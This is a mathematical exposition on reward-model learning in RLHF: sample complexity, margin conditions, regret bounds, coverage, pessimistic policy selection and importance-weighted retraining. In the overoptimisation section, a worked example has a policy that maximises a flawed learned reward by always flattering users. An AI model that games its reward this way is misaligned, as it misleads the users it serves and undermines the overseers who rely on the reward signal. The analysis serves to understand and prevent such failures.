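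With $\beta = 1{,}000$, a choice is uncertain only when the midpoint of the comparison lies within a few thousandths of $\theta$. Among 100 comparisons, few midpoints fall that close, so the noise hardly matters. In larger samples many do, and the error shrinks at the root-n rate. A learning curve measured only on small samples could suggest a $1/n$ rate that later disappears. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, likewise find that, for normally distributed features, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy has three regimes, depending on how noisy the choices are.

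A small jump may also help little. If the choice probability jumps by $a$ at a tie and is otherwise smooth, Jourdan and Flammarion's heuristic suggests that the jump starts to help at about $a = n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 comparisons, that threshold is 0.1, so a jump from 0.45 to 0.55 would barely help.

### Margin conditions

If few responses are nearly tied, a reward model can choose well before its values are accurate. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, make this precise for a fixed, finite list of responses. Let $y^*$ be the best response to prompt $x$. Their margin condition requires that, for every other response $y'$ and every $t$ between 0 and $1/2$,

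$$P_x\Big(P(y^* \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 \le t\Big) \le c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

The outer probability is over prompts. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the condition becomes trivial, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, almost no prompts have a close runner-up. If the best response's winning probability is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1 across prompts, it is within $t$ of one half for a share $2t$ of prompts, so $\alpha = 1/2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the condition also limits how often the reward gap is small.

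Regret is the average true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Luo and colleagues bound regret in terms of $e$, the root-mean-square error of the reward model. They prove that regret is at most a constant times $(e^2)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$ under a margin assumption with parameter $\alpha$, and at most a constant times $(e^2)^{1/3}$ without that assumption.

These bounds can be tightened. For two responses, let $g$ be the true gap between their rewards, and let $u$ be the error in the estimated difference, with root-mean-square size $e$. The model picks the worse response only if $|u| \ge g$, and its regret is then $g$. Average regret is therefore at most $e$ without any margin condition, which is smaller than $e^{2/3}$ when $e < 1$.

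With a margin, we can split the prompts at a gap of $\eta$. Write $k = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Prompts with a smaller gap make up a share of order $\eta^k$ and lose at most $\eta$ each. On the others, a mistake requires $|u| \ge g > \eta$, so the loss is at most $|u| \le u^2/\eta$. Hence, up to a constant,

$$\text{regret} \le \eta^{1+k} + \frac{e^2}{\eta}.$$

Choosing $\eta = e^{2/(2+k)}$ gives a bound of order $e^{2/(2-\alpha)}$. Luo and colleagues get a weaker exponent because their proof bounds the loss from every mistake on a wide gap by the largest possible reward. The table shows what both bounds imply when $e$ shrinks at the root-n rate.

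| Margin | Regret, Luo and colleagues | Regret, split by gap |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\alpha = 0$) | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\alpha = 1/2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| $\alpha$ close to 1 | close to $1/n$ | close to $1/n$ |

Regret can fall even faster if the reward error is small on every prompt, not just on average, as it is for a linear reward with bounded features. The model then misorders a pair only when the reward gap is smaller than the model's largest error. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the share of prompts with such a gap is proportional to that error, and so is the loss on each. Since the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the regret is of order $1/n$. With a hundred times as much data, the reward error falls by a factor of 10, the share of misordered pairs also by about 10, and the regret by about 100.

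The estimated ordering improves fastest when the reward gap stays fixed as comparisons are added. In the running example, where A beats B 75% of the time, the estimate ranks B above A in 0.4% of samples of 20 comparisons and in fewer than one in a million samples of 100. The standard error of the reward difference falls only from 0.52 to 0.23 over the same range.

For neural networks, a margin improves the rate but does not remove the dimension problem described in the previous section. Luo and colleagues' bound on regret is of order $n^{-\beta/((d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha))}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ now measures the smoothness of the reward and $d$ is the input dimension. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, halving the bound requires about 2 million times as much data without a margin ($\alpha = 0$), 16,000 times as much with $\alpha = 1/2$, and 128 times as much as $\alpha$ approaches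 1.

Luo and colleagues say their results support collecting clear preferences and perhaps filtering out ambiguous pairs. In a simulation with two responses per prompt, they replaced the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rose as the share increased. But these values were unrelated to the true rewards, so the simulation measures the damage from bad labels and doesn't test whether naturally close pairs slow learning.

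The margin condition also applies to the responses the reward model will later choose among. Removing close pairs from the training data doesn't move those responses further apart. It can even make the estimate worse, because close pairs are needed to locate the parameter precisely. If the annotator with an ideal length never sees a midpoint within 0.05 of $\theta$, the feasible gap never becomes narrower than 0.1, however many answers she gives. The estimate will correctly order all pairs like those in the data but may misorder pairs with midpoints closer to $\theta$.

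### Are these conditions plausible for human annotators?

Human choices are not noise-free, since the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their own choices. A fixed scoring program or a language-model judge that always returns the same answer comes closer to being noise-free, but the fast rate would still require a reward model that can reproduce its ordering.

A constant error rate is harder to rule out, because it could produce the same overall agreement as smooth noise. As the reward difference goes to zero, however, the probability that two independent answers to the same pair agree approaches 50% under Bradley–Terry but stays at 62.5% under a constant 25% error rate. A developer could test for this by collecting repeated judgments and sorting the pairs by reward difference, estimated from other data.

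Overall agreement rates don't determine the margin either. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same winning probability, that rate would imply that the favourite wins 84% of the time, and no pair would be close to a tie. But the rate would be the same if half the pairs were exact ties and the favourite won 97.5% of the time in the other half.

Bakshi and colleagues found unusually decisive votes between versions of one chatbot, which is a little evidence that people may respond more sharply to small differences than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But a steeper curve through one half still gives the root-n rate. A true jump in the curve would mean that people detect an arbitrarily small difference in quality as reliably as a somewhat larger one, which seems unlikely for qualities such as tone or clarity.

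A margin is more believable, at least for questions with a right answer, because a correct response usually has a much higher reward than a wrong one. It is less believable among several correct responses. If their rewards vary continuously and independently, the share of prompts on which the best two are within $t$ of each other is typically proportional to $t$, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$. Luo and colleagues' bound then gives regret of order $e$, which already holds for two responses without any margin. The sharper bounds can improve only the regret, and the reward values still converge no faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

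## Does a consistent reward model lead to a good policy?

A consistent reward model leads to a good policy only if the comparisons carry enough information about the responses that the trained policy produces. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, such as a language model trained to get high scores from the reward model. Consistency means that the reward model's error shrinks on pairs drawn from the comparison distribution. But training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and annotators may have compared them rarely or never.

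Zhu and colleagues cite Gao and others, who observed in 2022 that as a policy trains on a learned reward, the true reward first rises and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### How a small average error becomes a large regret

The previous section bounded regret by $e$, the reward model's root-mean-square error, for a policy that chooses between the same pairs that annotators compared. For other pairs, regret can be much larger than $e$. Suppose 0.1% of comparisons are between a flattering answer and the best honest one. The flattering answer's true reward is 2 units lower, but the reward model scores it 1 unit higher. If the reward model makes no other errors, $e = 3\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.095$. A policy that maximises the estimated reward always flatters, so its regret is 2.

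This failure happens only if the policy can produce a response that the reward model overrates by more than the true gap. The response must also be so rare among the comparisons that the error barely affects the average. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) lists *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri, Lang and others, 2025) among the works that trace overoptimisation to a change of distribution.

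We can work out how much coverage prevents the failure. Take the pairs made up of the best response to a prompt and the response the policy chooses. Let $W$ be the largest ratio between how often such a pair comes up in use and how often annotators compared it. The mean squared error on these pairs is then at most $We^2$. The argument in the previous section then gives

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{W}\,e.$$

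In the example, $W = 1{,}000$ and the bound is 3. If $W$ stays fixed as comparisons accumulate, $e$ goes to zero and so does the regret. But if $e$ shrinks at the root-n rate, the same guarantee requires 1,000 times as many comparisons as it would with $W = 1$.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy's probabilities within a finite factor of the original ones. If the estimated rewards for a prompt span a range $R$ and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the optimal policy makes no response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. For $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a strength that Ackermann and colleagues use, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee, though the penalty may still work well in practice.

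### Four responses and one decisive comparison

Zhu and colleagues prove that maximising the estimated reward can fail even when the reward is linear and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Their example has one prompt and four responses, and the reward depends on two features with true weights $-1$ and $0.1$. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The last column gives the large-sample estimates when response 2 wins the comparison with response 3.

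| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Response 2 wins with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. If it does, the estimate of the first weight rises as far as the limit on the weights allows, to 1.36 when the true value is $-1$, because no other comparison gives information about that weight. The policy then picks response 1, which is 1 unit worse than response 4, so the expected regret is about 0.27 in large samples. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

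This reward model looks accurate on the compared pairs. At 10,000 comparisons, its root-mean-square error on them is about 0.03, and the error keeps shrinking at the root-n rate because the badly estimated weight affects only one comparison.

The example depends on a design that changes with $n$. If annotators compared responses 2 and 3 in a fixed 1% of cases, both weights would converge and the policy would eventually pick response 4. So the theorem doesn't describe a reward model that is consistent for every response. It applies to developers who keep adding new prompts and responses, because at any time some of these will have appeared in only one comparison.

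### Choosing by a lower bound

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy whose reward is highest in the worst case that the data allow. They take all weight vectors within a distance $f$ of the estimate, where $f$ is the estimation bound from the section on linear rewards, and use the lowest reward that any of them gives the policy. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ chooses, and let $v$ be a fixed reference vector. The lower bound is

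$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta_n - f\,\big\|(\Sigma_n+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$

The subtracted term is large for policies that differ from the reference in ways that few compared pairs do.

In the example, a single comparison can't rule out a strongly negative first weight, so responses 1 and 2 have worst-case rewards below $-1$. The second weight has a standard error of 0.02 at 10,000 comparisons. With a margin of two standard errors, the worst-case reward is about 0.06 for response 4 and exactly 0 for response 3, so the pessimistic policy picks response 4.

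The proof splits the regret of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ against the best policy $\pi^*$. With $J$ for the true average reward relative to the reference,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. If $\hat J$ is the ordinary estimate, the last bracket is the amount by which we overestimate the chosen policy, and maximisation favours policies for which this is large. If $\hat J$ is a valid lower bound, the last bracket can't be positive either. Only the underestimate for the best policy remains, which gives, up to a constant,

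$$\text{regret} \le f\,\big\|(\Sigma_n+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\big\|.$$

The norm on the right is the coverage constant. It only has to be bounded for the best policy, so the comparisons don't need to cover bad policies. In the earlier example, where 99% of pairs differ in one feature and 1% in another, the constant is about 1 if the best policy differs from the reference in the common feature and 10 if it differs in the rare one. The rare case takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The same bound holds if we replace the best policy with any other, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the pessimistic choice still does nearly as well as any policy they do cover.

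Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any method, the worst-case regret over problems with a coverage constant of at most $\Lambda$ is at least of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ once $n$ is large enough.

The constants are again a practical obstacle. If the universal constant in $f$ were 1, the theorem's 95% version would need about 50 million comparisons to choose response 4 over response 3. With fewer, it would choose response 3 and lose 0.1.

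The method is harder to justify for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, so a confidence set based on it never narrows to the true reward. They suggest that the penalty used for InstructGPT acts as a practical form of pessimism. But that penalty depends on how unusual a response is for the starting model, not on how uncertain the response's reward is. A common response can still have a poorly estimated reward if annotators rarely saw pairs that differ in the relevant feature.

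### The connectivity degree

A reward model also carries information from one pair to another, so annotators needn't have compared the exact pairs that come up later. Pukdee and colleagues measure how much information carries over with the connectivity degree. For comparison distribution $P$, test distribution $Q$ and a class $\mathcal H$ of reward functions, its general form is

$$\lambda(P,Q;\mathcal H) = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]},$$

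where $\Delta f$ is the reward difference that $f$ gives a pair. The degree is small if two reward functions can nearly agree on the compared pairs and still disagree widely on the test pairs. If the class contains the true reward, the mean squared error on test pairs is at most $1/\lambda$ times the error on compared pairs.

If no pair is more than $W$ times as common among the test pairs as among the compared pairs, $\lambda$ is at least $1/W$. Shared parameters can make $\lambda$ much larger than this bound. For a linear reward, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the averages of $zz^\top$ over compared and test pairs. Suppose again that 99% of compared pairs differ in one feature and 1% in another, but test pairs are split equally between the two. Then $\lambda = 0.02$, so the squared error can be up to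 50 times as large on test pairs as on compared pairs. If both true weights equal 1, it is about 25 times as large on average.

Enlarging the class cannot raise $\lambda$, because the infimum is then taken over more functions. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest calculating $\lambda$ for linear rewards as a check on richer models. A low value for the linear class is a bad sign for any class of networks that contains it.

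Good connectivity still doesn't guarantee a correct ordering if the true rewards are close. The model orders a pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the true gap, so for any $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge P(\text{true gap} \ge k) - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{k^2}.$$

In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they sampled the losing responses in the comparisons. Estimated connectivity was highest when the sampling was almost uniform, and fell more than a hundredfold when nearly all the losing responses came from the best or the worst ones. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee accuracy. Choosing the sampling distribution to maximise connectivity helped only when the true gaps were large.

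### A test on four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also tried the measure on public datasets. For each one, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They then tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled. UltraFeedback contains general instructions, whereas HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF put more emphasis on safety. The margin is the size of the trained model's reward differences.

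| Training data | Margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

The two safety datasets have the lowest connectivity and give the least accurate models, as the theory predicts. SHP has the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback gives the most accurate model. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's larger margins.

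That explanation is fairly weak. The margin in the accuracy bound is the true reward gap on the test pairs, and all four models share a test set, so it is the same for each. The margins in the table come from the trained models, and doubling a model's rewards would double its margin without changing the order of any pair. A simpler explanation is that UltraFeedback's training pairs resemble the test pairs in most directions. Connectivity reflects only the worst direction, which may hardly affect the actual reward.

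The connectivity values are also puzzlingly small. By definition, the degree is 1 when the training and test distributions match, yet UltraFeedback's value on its own test set is 0.0009. Sampling error may explain this, since the embeddings have thousands of dimensions and the smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. Taken literally, 0.0009 would allow the squared error to be about 1,100 times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. The values are more useful for comparing datasets than as guarantees, and four datasets are too few to test the theory closely.

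### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

In Zhu and colleagues' example, the model was correct but there was too little data in one direction. Ackermann and colleagues study a problem that remains even with unlimited data. When the model is misspecified, the pseudo-true parameter depends on the comparison distribution, so once training has changed the policy, a different parameter would fit best on the new policy's responses. The original estimate is therefore inconsistent for the parameter the developer now needs. This problem disappears if the reward model class contains the true reward and the starting model can produce every response, because the true reward then fits best under both distributions.

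They correct for the change by importance weighting, without collecting new labels. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current policy, they multiply the loss on each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}.$$

In the earlier example of a reward based on correct facts, suppose the policy raises the share of pairs that differ by three facts from 10% to 50%. Importance weighting then moves the limit from 0.82 to 0.45 using only the old comparisons.

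The method assumes that $\pi_1$ gives positive probability to every response that $\pi_i$ can produce. Language models satisfy this because they give every sequence of tokens some probability. The error bound also assumes that no weight exceeds some $W$, and the bound grows in proportion to $W$. If two responses are each 50 tokens long and the new policy makes each token 1.2 times as likely, the weight for the pair is $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million.

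Ackermann and colleagues therefore pull the weights towards 1, raising them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A weight of 10,000 becomes 1.009, and one of 1/10,000 becomes 0.991. They also retrain the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples. From then on, they penalise distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model.

The experiments used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human judges. On a summarisation task with a small language model, the share of summaries preferred to the reference summary rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were about three percentage points.

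Ackermann and colleagues' ablation suggests that much of the improvement comes from the new penalty. In single runs, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Because the shrunken weights differ so little from 1, these experiments are weak evidence that correcting the pseudo-true parameter causes the improvement. They acknowledge that their correction doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

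### Ratings or differences

A developer with numerical ratings can fit them directly or fit the differences between the ratings of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods when the true reward is $f(x,y) + b(x)$. The reward model can represent $f$, but the shift $b$ may depend on the prompt in any way.

Suppose each correct fact adds 1 to a rating, but graders are stricter on easy prompts. On an easy prompt, responses with 4 and 5 correct facts get ratings of 1 and 2. On a hard prompt, responses with 1 and 2 correct facts get 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to all four ratings slopes down by 0.5 per fact, so the policy would pick the worse response to both prompts, even if the developer added more prompts of these kinds. Fitting the differences within each prompt gives the correct slope of 1, because the effect of strictness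 cancels, as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss.

For finite classes of reward functions, Lee and colleagues prove that the error bound for differences has no term for this bias, but the bound for ratings has one at every sample size. For linear rewards, neither method is always better. If graders are equally strict on every prompt, taking differences can discard useful information. Suppose a rating equals a weight times the number of correct facts, plus random noise, and two responses to a prompt contain 10 and 11 facts. Fitting the two ratings directly estimates the weight with a standard error about 21 times smaller than fitting their difference.

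Both error bounds average over responses from the policy that generated the data. Lee and colleagues use a standard coverage argument to turn them into regret bounds for a policy that either maximises the estimated reward or is pessimistic. Taking differences therefore removes the bias from prompt-level shifts, but it still requires coverage and also needs at least two rated responses per prompt.

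### When many rewards fit the data equally well

Without coverage, the data may not determine a single set of rewards, even in the limit. In the earlier example where annotators never see response C, B's reward is 0 and A's is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in the limit, but C's could be anything between $-5$ and 5.

The developer can apply pessimism to this set by choosing the response with the highest worst-case reward. This doesn't require coverage, but the true reward must be in the set, which depends on the Bradley–Terry model and the assumed limits of $-5$ and 5. Relative to B, the worst-case rewards are 1.10 for A, 0 for B and $-5$ for C, so the developer picks A.

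However, the answer depends on the reference vector. Measured relative to C, the worst cases are $-3.90$ for A, $-5$ for B and 0 for C, so the same rule picks C, the response that nobody has compared. Zhu and colleagues observe that subtracting a reference vector doesn't change the policy, which is true of a policy that maximises the estimated reward but not always of a pessimistic one. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, which would rule out C as the reference here.

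Another option is to minimise the worst-case regret, which doesn't depend on a reference. Always choosing A risks losing 3.90 if C's reward is 5, and always choosing C risks losing 6.10 if it is $-5$. Choosing C at random 39% of the time and A otherwise limits the expected loss to 2.38 in either case, but a cautious developer might not want a policy that gives an untested answer that often. Comparing A with C would be more useful than either rule. C would win about 98% of the time if its reward were 5 and about 0.2% of the time if it were $-5$, so ten comparisons would almost certainly distinguish the two.
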